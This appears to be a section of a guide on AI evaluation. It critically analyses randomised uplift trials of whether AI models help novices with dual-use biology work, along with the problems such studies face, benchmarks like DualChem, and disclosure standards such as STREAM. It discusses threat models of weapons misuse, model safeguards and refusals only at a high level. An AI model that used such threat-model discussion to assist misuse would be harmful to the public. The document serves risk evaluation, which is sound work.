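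The trial follows most of the guidelines from Kelly and colleagues. The researchers registered a single main outcome in advance, and an independent statistician assigned the participants. Staff mixed the samples from both arms so that the assessors couldn't tell them apart. Only four people in the control arm reported using AI for help, and leaving them out did not change any conclusion. The 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions were split almost evenly between the arms, and the main analysis kept them in their assigned arms. Contrary to the guidelines, participants gained access to new models during the trial, including GPT-5 in August.

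Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −10 to +7 points, calculated from each arm's Wilson interval. (The standard formula gives −9 to +6.)

Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around a much larger effect, and so had the biologists and experienced forecasters whom they surveyed:

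| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 points | 2.15 |
| Forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% | 15.0 points | 2.25 |
| Result (95% interval) | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points (−10 to 7) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The interval for the difference excludes both predicted gains, but the interval for the ratio includes both predicted ratios. The trial therefore rules out a gain of 15 points among novices like these, but not a doubling of their success rate. The forecasters clearly underestimated how hard the tasks were, but the trial doesn't show whether they overestimated the proportional improvement from AI. METR says the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. That is reasonable even if AI doubles the success rate, because the rate without AI is so low.

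The researchers calculate that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise the rate to about 17%. They had recruited enough people to detect the effect they expected, but pilot work had made the tasks look much easier than they were.

### Evidence of partial progress

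Because so few people finished, most of the evidence that AI helped comes from other outcomes. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without it. This gain of 13.5 percentage points has a 95% interval from about −2 to 29, and a one-sided test gives a *p*-value of 0.059. People with AI also succeeded about six days earlier.

Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the *p*-value for cell culture falls to 0.025. But this analysis drops people after randomisation, which weakens the comparison. Cell culture was also one of four secondary tasks, and the researchers did not correct for testing all four. They write that AI "did improve" cell culture performance, but "probably improved" would be more accurate given these results.

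Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of them, the completion rate was higher in the AI arm. If the steps were independent and AI made no difference, a result this lopsided would occur by chance about five times in a million. But the steps are far from independent, because anybody who reaches the fifth step of a task has completed the first four. A model that takes the order of the steps into account gives a probability between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. This is decent evidence of some help, but much weaker than the raw count suggests.

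After the trial, the researchers also fitted a Bayesian mixed model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences in skill between participants and using partial pooling across the tasks. They estimated that success on the core tasks was 1.32 times as likely with AI (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35). For a new task of the same general kind, the estimate was 1.42 times (0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability that AI helps.

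The statistical model turns an observed ratio of 0.79 into an estimate of 1.32 because four successes with AI against five without is very weak evidence, while most of the other results favoured AI. This is sensible if AI helps about equally with all the tasks, but the participants' chats give some reason to doubt that. The AI models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often got details wrong in the DNA task. People with AI requested materials for that task sooner than the control arm but obtained the correct ones at a similar rate. It was also the only task that fewer people completed with AI than without. If the DNA task stops most novices, the pooled estimate overstates how much AI helps with the whole process.

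The estimate for a new task also depends heavily on the prior, because five tasks give little information about how much the effect varies between tasks. The researchers chose the statistical model after the trial, although three alternative versions gave broadly similar pooled results. The figure of 1.4 is best treated as a reasonable guess for planning the next trial.

Participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

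Heavy users of AI did not do clearly better at cell culture than light users, which Hong and colleagues take as evidence against a simple link between use and success. But their 95% interval is too wide to rule out a strong link, since it runs from somewhat lower odds of success for heavier users to nearly triple the odds. People who were struggling may also have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit.

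### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and over 17% with AI. Participants with AI could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4. These models were also available in the laboratory trial.

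The paper describes novices with AI as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of 18%, which is about 3.6 times as high. The distinction matters more when people often succeed unaided. From a baseline of 50%, the same odds ratio would raise accuracy to 81%, only 1.6 times as high.

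The gain appeared on seven of the eight sets. On a virology troubleshooting test, the average score rose from 5% without AI to 28% with it. The exception was a long design problem, on which people scored 53% with AI and 58% without it. Both groups had received the key scientific paper for that problem. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of AI's advantage, which would be in helping people find the right information. Their explanation is plausible but not established, because only about 15 people attempted the problem.

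The design is weaker than that of the laboratory trial. Only ten people, none with a science background, answered the six written question sets. They alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order, not a random one. Alternating controls well for differences in ability, but ten people is a small sample to generalise from. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and did the coding and long-form tasks, each with or without AI.

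Low motivation in the control group could also have inflated the gain. Participants earned an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers, so Zhang and colleagues argue that the control group had little reason to cheat. But the control group also had little reason to persist, and its members could stop once they thought they were no longer making progress. A novice facing a hard virology question with only a search engine might well give up early.

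Novices with AI scored higher than experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, but they had much more time. On the virology test, novices had up to 90 minutes per question and experts had 15 to 30. Experts might have scored higher than the novices if they had also had 90 minutes, so the comparison doesn't show that AI enables novices to perform as well as experts.

The study also reports that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This figure comes mostly from what participants wrote about their work, not from a test of the safeguards. The percentages in the same table fit a total of 77, but the study had only 57 people, so the researchers may have counted something other than individuals.

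### How both results can be true

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap between the two 2026 studies. The laboratory result, expressed as an odds ratio, is 0.78, with an interval from about 0.2 to 3.0. This slightly overlaps the computer study's interval (2.6 to 6.9), but as with benchmark scores, overlap is a poor test of whether two results differ. On a logarithmic scale, the estimates are about 2.3 standard errors apart. This calculation is rough because the laboratory study had only nine successes, but it suggests that the studies measured different effects.

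The most obvious difference between the studies is how much of the work the model could do. On a written question, a novice can copy the model's answer, but in the laboratory a novice with a correct answer still had several days of careful work to do. In the computer study, models working alone usually did better than novices using them. Models alone scored 49% on one set of molecular biology questions and 61% on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions, while novices with AI scored 25% and 42%. Much of the gain in that study therefore probably reflects the models' own ability to answer the questions, reduced by the novices' imperfect use of them.

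The novices at a computer also started with a well-formed question, usually written by an expert, whereas those in the laboratory had to work out for themselves what to ask.

A trial of practical work can fail to detect a large gain in knowledge. Suppose a novice needs both a correct plan and good technique to succeed, and the two are independent. AI raises the chance of a correct plan from 30% to 60%, but the chance of good enough technique stays at 15%. The success rate then doubles from 4.5% to 9%, an increase that a trial with 76 people per arm would usually miss.

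Which study is more relevant depends on the threat model. The laboratory trial is closer to reality for a complete beginner. A trained technician who lacks specialist knowledge may be limited mainly by information, so the computer study may be the better guide there, although neither study tested such technicians. The biology developer from the earlier examples wants to know whether its model could help a novice carry out experiments, so it should give more weight to the laboratory result.

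### What AI companies have reported

AI companies also run uplift trials before releasing a model and describe the trials in its system card, a document that accompanies the release. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials with novices found notable uplift on tasks about acquiring biological weapons. This result contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

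Outsiders have trouble judging such results. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants. Suppose a trial has nine people per arm, and their scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The margin of error for the difference between the arms' average scores would be about 20 points. An observed gain of 40 points would be convincing evidence that the model helps, but the true gain could be from 20 to 60. A gain of 15 points would be inconclusive, so a trial of this size can detect a large benefit but can't do much to rule out a smaller one.

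Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) say in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that published results often omit key details of method for safety reasons, and cite Anthropic as an example. A company has good reason to withhold tasks about biological weapons, but that reason doesn't apply to the number of participants, how it assigned them to groups, or the spread of their scores.

Some results never become public. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers in the summer of 2025 about 16 uplift studies. Nine of the studies were already public and four were under review, but the researchers did not expect to publish the other three because of security or commercial concerns. Only one person from an AI company agreed to an interview, despite several attempts to recruit more. Outsiders can't tell whether companies more often hold back alarming results, which would make the public record understate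 AI's effect, or trials that found nothing, which would make it overstate the effect.

### Software developers

Outside biology, the best-known surprising result comes from a 2025 trial by METR, which Paskov and colleagues cite as a case where AI did not improve people's performance. Sixteen experienced software developers worked on open-source projects they knew well, and took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. METR randomised tasks instead of people, so each developer worked under both conditions. This removes most of the effect of differences in skill between developers, which makes such a small trial more informative. But the 16 developers may not represent other programmers, and the AI tools dated from early 2025.

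In February 2026, METR said it had to change the design. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some held back tasks because they might have to do them without it. Leaving out those tasks can badly distort the estimate. Suppose AI saves 40% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and nothing on the rest. If the tasks are equally long, the average saving is 20%. But if the developer submits only the tasks where AI makes no difference, the trial will show no saving. Randomising the submitted tasks can't correct for the missing ones, so a later estimate from the same design would probably understate the benefit.

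The table lists the studies with enough published detail to compare. Their results can't be read as a trend over time, because the tasks, participants and measures changed along with the models.

| Study | Participants | Models | Task and time | Result with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mouton and colleagues | 15 teams of three | Two language models from summer 2023 | Written attack plans; seven weeks | No significant difference |
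| OpenAI | 50 biologists and 50 students | GPT-4 | Five written tasks; up to five hours | Accuracy up 0.88 points out of 10 (biologists) and 0.25 (students); not significant after correction |
| METR's developer trial | 16 software developers | Early-2025 tools | Tasks on their own projects | 19% slower |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Leading models from mid-2025 | Laboratory work; eight weeks | Core tasks: 5.2% against 6.6%, a difference of −1.4 points (−10 to 7) |
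| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Mostly leading models from mid-2025 | Computer-based biology; up to 13 hours per task | Accuracy over 17% against about 5%, an odds ratio of 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |

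## What can an uplift study not show?

An uplift study estimates how certain AI models affect certain people on certain tasks. People who decide on safeguards usually want to know about newer models, other users and untested tasks. Paskov and colleagues used interviews with 16 researchers who had run uplift studies to list nine problems that make it risky to generalise in this way.

They approached 53 people, found first through published studies and then through interviewees' suggestions. The 16 who agreed discussed 16 studies, 15 of them randomised trials. The median study had 110 participants, and sizes ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000. Seven studies looked at worst-case misuse. The researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies.

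The sample was narrow, since 14 of the 16 researchers interviewed worked at US institutions and only one worked at an AI company. The list of problems may therefore miss some that companies face when they test a model shortly before release. Later interviews produced few new themes, which suggests that the list is fairly complete for researchers like these. But interviews can't show how often each problem occurs or how much it distorts results.

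Paskov and colleagues also judged how specific each problem is to language models. They put only one problem, a model that changes during the study, in the most specific category. Four others have precedents in other fields, but the usual remedies don't work well enough. These are unclear control conditions, uneven skill with AI, contamination and spillover between arms, and participants' expectations. The remaining four are familiar problems that language models mostly make more common or more severe: tasks that cover only one pathway, stand-in participants, thin documentation and results that age.

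### Tasks and control conditions

A study of misuse can test only a few of the ways to cause harm. Suppose an attacker could choose among five routes, each with a 2% chance of success without AI. If AI raises the chance to 20% on one route and doesn't affect the rest, a trial of any of the other four will find no uplift. But an attacker who asks the AI which route to take may choose the one with the 20% chance.

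Some interviewees proposed that organisations build shared libraries of tasks, which would spread the cost and cover more routes. But they would have to agree on which routes matter, and a library of realistic misuse tasks could be dangerous if it leaked. A route missing from the library might also go untested in every study. A cheaper suggestion is to ask experts and decision-makers how well a trial's task represents the real threat, and to record what each possible result would mean, before the trial begins. A company would then find it harder to dismiss the task as unrealistic after the trial showed uplift.

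Researchers also disagree about what to compare a model with. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* measures uplift as help beyond publicly available research and tools, such as internet search and community forums. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead compares the developer's model with a similar open model, and reports that neither the developer's uplift trial nor an outside evaluation showed a gain. A model could provide a lot of uplift by one standard and none by the other.

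Open models improve too, so developers could keep reporting "no gain" while the share of novices who succeed keeps rising. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem. The interviewees wanted standard control conditions for common settings. These would need regular updates as ordinary tools change, and each update would make new results harder to compare with old ones.

### Stand-in participants and uneven skill

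Researchers cannot recruit real attackers for a trial, so they use students or professionals, whose motives differ. Substitutions also happen in ordinary studies because of cost. One interviewee recruited law students because practising lawyers were too expensive. Students might gain more from AI than lawyers because they know less, or gain less because they miss its mistakes, so it is hard to tell whether the substitution makes the measured uplift too high or too low.

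Staggered roll-outs could help with this. If a company releases a product to some customers before others, researchers can compare the two groups and study real users at little extra cost. But the groups may differ in other ways, for example if paying customers get access first. The company can avoid this by choosing the order at random. The method suits productivity studies much better than misuse studies, because successful attacks are rare and the company would be releasing the model before it knew the risk.

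Participants also differ in how well they use AI. The interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift for someone who had never used a chatbot, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. Researchers can measure this skill, balance it between the arms or train all participants. Training takes time and makes the participants less like untrained users.

### Models that change during the study

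A silent update is the hardest of the nine problems to handle because researchers may not notice it. One interviewee, who was preparing a cybersecurity study, saw a model start to refuse many more requests even though its name had not changed. The team no longer had access to the earlier version.

Suppose 10% of people succeed at a task without AI and 30% succeed with it. Halfway through the study, the provider tightens its safety filter, and the success rate with AI falls to 14%. If equal numbers of people attempt the task before and after the change, the estimated uplift will be 12 percentage points. The true uplift was 20 points before the change and 4 points after it, so the estimate is wrong for both versions.

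If the model is updated during the study and everyone in the AI arm gets the update at once, the comparison with the control arm is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If only some of them get it, people in the same arm receive different treatments. Refusals may rise in the chat logs, but researchers can't easily tell whether the model changed or the participants began asking riskier questions.

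In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, participants gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. The researchers recorded these dates, so readers can see that the trial barely tested Claude Opus 4.1.

The main remedy is for the provider to guarantee a fixed snapshot, which is one version of the model, its instructions and its filters, for the whole study. The provider has to keep that version running, and researchers have to trust that nothing has changed. Without this guarantee, researchers could send the model the same 100 prompts every week to check for changes. A rise from 5 refusals to 20 would be a clear warning, but a rise from 5 to 8 could easily be chance, and a subtle decline in the quality of the advice would be even harder to detect.

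### Contamination, spillover and expectations

Control participants can often get hold of a chatbot, unlike patients in a drug trial, who usually can't obtain the drug outside their assigned treatment. Some interviewees suggested an amnesty period after the study, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. This is easy to do, but some people will still not admit it, and others may cheat more if they know about the amnesty in advance.

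When control participants admit to using AI, their admissions are better used to estimate how much this contamination has diluted the effect. The interviewees would use them to exclude data, which undermines the randomisation. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, four of the 76 control participants admitted in a survey that they had used AI. If the true number was 12 and everyone in the AI arm used AI, a real gain of 10 percentage points would still have appeared as 8.4 points. Contamination on that scale therefore can't explain why the trial found no gain.

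In a spillover, people with AI pass on what they learn to people without it. Researchers can reduce spillovers by putting the two groups in different rooms, shifts or cities. This takes more staff and space, and makes the study less like a workplace where colleagues share advice.

Participants' expectations can also affect the result, since people know whether they have AI. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a randomised study in which five people tried to reproduce the results of 20 research papers, with and without an AI agent. They finished sooner with the agent and recovered better from obstacles. However, all five co-wrote the paper, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced how they worked. Others can use the published session logs to check what they did, but not how hard they were trying.

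Participants' expectations are less of a concern in the laboratory trial, because both arms reported similar effort and frustration throughout. Paskov and colleagues note that a study meant to predict real use may not need to remove expectations, since real users have them too.

### Thin documentation and results that age

One interviewee complained that developers' reports often omit whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam. For sensitive studies, the interviewees suggested giving full details only to vetted readers and asking an advisory board what is safe to publish. Everyone else then has to trust those readers. Researchers can also negotiate a contractual right to publish, but a team that relies on the developer for model access may have little bargaining power.

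Even a well-documented result becomes less relevant as models and users change. A trial can at best measure how well users can do a task with AI today. One interviewee said that people often confuse this with how well users would do the task after several years of practice with a model released now. Repeating the trial with a newer model means recruiting new participants, which costs far more than rerunning a benchmark.

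Paskov and colleagues recommend basing policy on several studies with different designs, and adding forecasts where the situation is changing quickly. This works only if the studies don't share the same fault. Ten trials with inexperienced AI users might produce similar results and all underestimate what practised users could do.

### What one null result leaves open

A developer in late 2026 might want to cite the laboratory trial as evidence that its new model is safe to release. Kelly and colleagues suggest a template for stating such results without exaggeration. Filled in for this trial, it would read roughly: Among 153 novices in the Boston area, eight weeks of access to leading mid-2025 models changed the share who completed three core laboratory tasks by −1.4 percentage points (95% interval −10 to 7), compared with internet access alone.

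That leaves several questions open:

- How much would AI help experts? The trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Trained biologists would be better at spotting bad advice but would also need less advice, so the effect on them could be larger or smaller.
- Would newer models help more? Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, analysed the participants' transcripts and found that the mid-2025 models often gave incorrect advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate. Poor manual skills were therefore probably not the only obstacle, but novices with better advice would still have to carry it out.
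- Would more practised users do better? Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. People who uploaded more images did not do clearly better at growing cells, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a benefit.
- Does AI help with other pathways? The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did not combine the separate tasks into one complete process. AI might help with those steps or with a different route altogether.

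None of this is evidence that the new model is dangerous, but a null result becomes outdated faster than a positive one. If mid-2025 models had clearly helped novices, a more capable model with similar safeguards would probably help them at least as much. The lack of a clear benefit from the older models is a much weaker reason to expect no benefit from a newer one. The developer could cite the trial as evidence against very large effects on novices in 2025, but it would need new evidence about its own model.

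### METR's five lessons

In February 2026, METR published five lessons from the trial, written as a personal view by someone who helped run it. The post also encourages people to apply for jobs at Active Site, the organisation behind the trial, so the writer is not a fully impartial advocate of more trials.

Its main lesson is that rigorous trials don't fit commercial release schedules. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, while a trial can take many weeks. Four new frontier models came out during this trial. METR therefore proposes a separate programme of trials, ideally every six months, to check the benchmarks that companies run before each release. It limits this proposal to releases that a company can at least partly reverse. A company can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts, for instance, but it can't recall a model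 that people have already downloaded.

Running a trial every six months would be a big improvement, but the results would still lag behind the models. This trial began in June 2025, and its results appeared nearly eight months later. With the same delay, the latest published result would always come from a trial that started 8 to 14 months earlier.

METR's second lesson is that the main obstacle is a shortage of skilled staff, especially for operations. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench and an estimated $0.4 million for a virology benchmark, but it took four people more than a year. METR says that adding another model is straightforward once researchers have recruited the participants. That is true if everyone in the AI arm can use all the models, but then the trial can't show which model helped. Estimating each model's effect requires a separate arm for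 each model and more people per arm. Detecting a doubling of the control arm's 6.6% success rate with 80% power would take about 320 people per arm, four times as many as this trial had.

Third, some important threats will be much harder to study. A trial of expert teams designing new weapons would need participants who are difficult to recruit, a way to measure success in original research, and stricter oversight. METR wants researchers to start piloting such studies now.

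Fourth, METR warns against relying on trials alone, because nobody knows whether they overestimate or underestimate real-world effects. For example, outside developers may take months to build tools that make a model more useful. Transparent methods and predictions registered in advance make the results easier to interpret.

Companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. METR thinks the filters that block questions about biological and similar weapons probably took months to build. This advice holds even if trials turn out to be inaccurate, since a company that waits for a clear result may have no protection ready when it gets one.

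### Can a benchmark replace a trial?

METR's plan depends on benchmarks being able to track risk between trials, which would take a lot of work. For example, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, in October 2026, but the results that FedScoop reports come only from tests of models.

The results are still useful for assessing safeguards. Experts chose questions with both harmless and harmful uses, and models usually answered even when they identified the possible harm. The models were no more likely to answer high-benefit, low-risk questions than low-benefit, high-risk ones.

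Estimating uplift requires knowing what novices can do without the model. The best models on DualChem score about 67%. If novices could answer 45% of the questions with a search engine, copying such a model's answers would raise their score by 22 percentage points. If they could answer only 5%, the gain would be 62 points. Giving novices some of the questions would be a fairly easy way to measure this baseline.

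Even then, the result would measure only how well people answer questions. METR notes that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, yet novices with access to o3 and other models did not complete significantly more of the laboratory work. People also don't always get the best answers a model can give. In the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often did better than novices using them. Scale AI, which took part in that study, acknowledges that people would still have to turn such knowledge into real-world action.

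Other developers make more modest claims. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduces MedChemBench, a set of 99 problems from drug research on which GPT-6 Astra scored 83.3%. According to Infobae's *OpenAI creó una prueba para medir si la IA puede razonar* (2026), OpenAI cautions that the results don't establish whether models can improve decisions in a laboratory. GPT-6 Astra earned 95.4% of the credit for reconstructing molecules but about half for choosing compounds and predicting their numerical properties. The overall score would therefore mislead a chemist who mainly needs help deciding what to test next.

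To validate DualChem as a substitute for trials, researchers could choose four models with different scores and randomly assign novices to one of them or to the internet alone. The novices would then do harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the threat. It would be encouraging if models with higher scores helped people more, but four models would fall into the right order by chance once in 24 times, and a trial with 150 people in each of the five arms would already need 750 participants. The researchers should therefore also use the pattern to predict the uplift from a fifth model, register the prediction and then test it.

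Researchers would have to repeat the work for trained chemists, who need different kinds of help than novices do. They would also have to recheck their findings as models change, because a model could raise its score by learning facts that novices can already look up.

Between scheduled trials, benchmarks can help researchers decide when to run the next one. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information about models, and that recent progress was concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real-world risks. A sharp rise on those difficult tasks would be a good reason to start a trial early instead of waiting for the next six-monthly one.

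## What should an evaluation report disclose?

Most people who rely on an evaluation see only a report, usually a developer's system card, and have to judge from it whether the result supports the developer's conclusion. They can judge very little from a line such as "the model scored 62% on a virology test", because the test may have had 20 questions or 2,000, virologists may score 30% or 90% on it, and the model may have refused some of the questions.

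### What readers need to know

To interpret a score, readers need to know what construct the test measures, which threat model it relates to, the baseline, the margin of error and what the result can't show. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on six chemical and biological tests only with those of other Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how good it was. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added experts' scores from published research. The model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Reed and colleagues note that the experts took a harder version of one test than the model did, so this comparison needs a caveat.

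To check a result, readers need to know the number of questions, their source, the answer format, how well the grader agrees with experts, and any departure from the evaluator's plan or the benchmark's usual method. OpenAI's report on o3 gave that model and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on a virology test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models on its recommended version, which asks for every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had named the answer format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only later. Still, OpenAI could have added a sentence explaining that an easier format can hide differences between models, so that readers would not conclude from the equal scores that o3 was no better.

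Another team also needs the number of runs and every setting of the model and the harness to repeat a test. In a public report on two pre-release versions of a model, SecureBio specifies the reasoning setting ("xhigh"), the answer formats and which version it tested on its question sets.

The number of attempts allowed per task can greatly change a model's measured success rate. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, records that Anthropic gave models 30 attempts at hacking challenges and OpenAI gave them 12. A model with a 5% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt has a 46% chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts and a 79% chance in 30. The institute found no mention of tools or repeated attempts in the reports from Google DeepMind and Meta.

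Readers also need to know how hard the evaluators tried to elicit the model's abilities and whether its safeguards were on. A low score is fairly good evidence that a model lacks a skill if the evaluators spent six weeks on elicitation, but weak evidence if they spent an afternoon with one prompt.

### How STREAM works

STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, turns most of these needs into a checklist. They revised it after feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its scope is narrow in three ways:

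- It covers benchmarks for chemical and biological capabilities. Red-teaming and uplift studies are outside the first version, though much of it would also suit tests of hacking skills.
- It counts only what is in the report itself. If a human baseline appears only in the benchmark's original paper, the developer gets no credit for it.
- It grades the reporting, not the test or the model. A badly flawed evaluation can earn full marks if the report describes it well enough for readers to see the flaws.

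The first limit excludes many evaluations. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* estimates that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. For each criterion, a report earns half credit for meeting the minimum requirements and full credit for meeting the further ones too. The table gives one example from each group.

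| Group | Criteria | Minimum | Added for full credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threat relevance | 3 | A sample question and answer, redacted if necessary | Whether the sample is typical of the test |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Which model graded the answers | Whether anyone modified that model for grading |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Prompting, sampling, tools and harness | Details such as token limits, temperature and how the evaluators designed the prompts |
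| Model performance | 3 | A measure of uncertainty | The number of runs |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How many people took the test, and their expertise | How the evaluators recruited them |
| Results interpretation | 5 | Which results would have led to a higher risk rating | Whether the developer registered those conditions in advance |

Some criteria are alternatives, so a typical evaluation has to meet at most 23. Three criteria apply only to human graders and three only to model graders. Another three apply only if there is a human baseline, and two only if there isn't. The last group of criteria applies once to the whole report.

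A satisfied criterion earns 1 point, a partly satisfied one 0.5 and an unsatisfied one 0. Extra detail can't make up for an unmet minimum requirement, so a developer that gives the number of runs but no margin of error earns 0 for that criterion. If 23 criteria apply and a report satisfies 10, partly satisfies 6 and misses 7, it earns 10 + 6 × 0.5 = 13 points.

McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it satisfies every criterion. For reports that fall short, it is more useful to look at which criteria they miss than at the total score, which is crude because it weights every criterion equally. A report loses one point for omitting the model version and one point for omitting a forecast of the model's future performance, but the first omission is much worse.

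The last group of criteria goes well beyond ordinary scientific reporting. A developer has to predict how better tools might improve the model's performance over the next three to six months, or up to two years if it will publish the model's weights. It also has to state how much time its safety team had to consider the results before release, and describe any serious disagreement about them. The time is easy to report, and readers can learn a lot from it about how carefully the company made its decision. The criterion on disagreement is weaker, because outsiders can't check a company's statement that nobody disagreed.

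The standard comes with a three-page template of fill-in-the-blank sentences. Developers complete the first part once, giving the threat models, model versions, usual elicitation methods and overall conclusion. They complete the second part for each test, adding only the details specific to that test.

An appendix offers provisional advice on uplift studies, drawn from interviews with people who have run them. The advice is to report how the researchers chose the task, what they meant by "novice", how they recruited participants, and what effect the study was large enough to detect. They should also describe participants' experience with AI, any training, the models and safeguards, and how they watched for rule-breaking. Some of the advice concerns problems particular to laboratories, such as a participant contaminating a shared workbench, which may make other people's samples fail too. The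 33 trial guidelines from Kelly and colleagues are a fuller guide to designing uplift studies, but the appendix's list is a reasonable minimum for reporting one.

### From one line to a full entry

The table rewrites the line about the virology test to meet the standard. The model, the test and all the figures are invented.

| Group | Invented entry |
| --- | --- |
| Threat relevance | Measures written troubleshooting in virology, for a threat model in which a novice with a science degree tries to grow a known virus. Does not measure manual skill. A score below 30%, the average for novices with internet access, would be strong evidence that the model lacks the skill. A score above 45%, the expert average, would lead to an uplift trial. An outside institute received both thresholds before testing. Sample question, of average difficulty: why did cells come off their flask after a change of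 medium? Sample answer: the medium was too cold, so warm it first. |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 240 free-text questions by eight virologists; two others checked every rubric. The plan had 244 questions, but four proved ambiguous after the first run. Counting those as failures gives 61%. An unmodified language model, Grader G, marked each answer once as right or wrong against the rubric (prompt in the appendix). On 200 random answers, it agreed with the consensus of two virologists 92% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.83). |
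| Model elicitation | Version M-7b, which lacks the released model's refusal training and filters, and refused no questions. On harmless biology questions it scored 71% and the released model 72%. Web search but no other tools; a simple harness; up to 100,000 tokens per answer; temperature 1; one answer per question in each run; no fine-tuning. Two people spent three weeks comparing 12 prompts on 60 separate questions (final prompt in the appendix). |
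| Model performance | 62% (95% interval 57% to 67%), averaged over five runs. Without web search, 55%. Released model with safeguards on, 6%. No other condition gave a higher score. A search of the training data found none of the questions. |
| Baseline performance | 24 virologists with PhDs, recruited through professional societies, averaged 45% (95% interval 38% to 52%). Each answered 20 random questions with the internet but no AI, and had up to 30 minutes per question. They took 14 minutes on average and earned $100 an hour plus a bonus for correct answers. |
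| Results interpretation | The model probably exceeds experts at written troubleshooting, so the developer will keep its filters on and run an uplift trial. This test and an outside red-team exercise were the main evidence. A gain of ten percentage points in the trial would raise the risk rating, and the institute has this condition on file. Better tools may add about five points within six months, which would not change the rating, but the next major model may reach a higher one. The safety team had 12 days to consider the results. One of its five members wanted to delay the release; the chief executive heard the objection and overruled it. |

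The interval is for generalized accuracy. It assumes that the questions are independent, with a variance of 0.15 between questions and 0.086 between runs.

Readers of this entry can challenge the developer on details that the original line left out. They could object that the experts used less than half their time and might have done better with a larger bonus, or that the model had web search but no specialist biology tools. They could also ask why the developer released the model before the trial.

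### Other formats

Several other groups have proposed formats, including two with confusingly similar names. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary of one model's results, including the languages and kinds of input that the developer tested. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, all from Meta, 2025) proposes 27 questions about an evaluation method, regardless of which model is tested. The questions cover who made the evaluation and when, what it measures, what data it uses, how it works, and how reliable and valid it is.

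*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes software that gathers existing records. One of its sources is Every Eval Ever, which is both a shared format for recording the scores and settings of individual runs and a public collection of those records. Converters translate the output of common testing programs, such as Inspect AI, into that format.

| Format | What one record describes | Who completes it | Demonstrated use |
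| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STREAM | One test in a developer's safety report | The developer | Three of its creators graded three reports |
| EvalCards | One model's results on many benchmarks | The developer | Its creators completed cards for three models |
| Eval Factsheets | One evaluation method | The benchmark's owner | Its creators documented benchmarks such as ImageNet and HumanEval |
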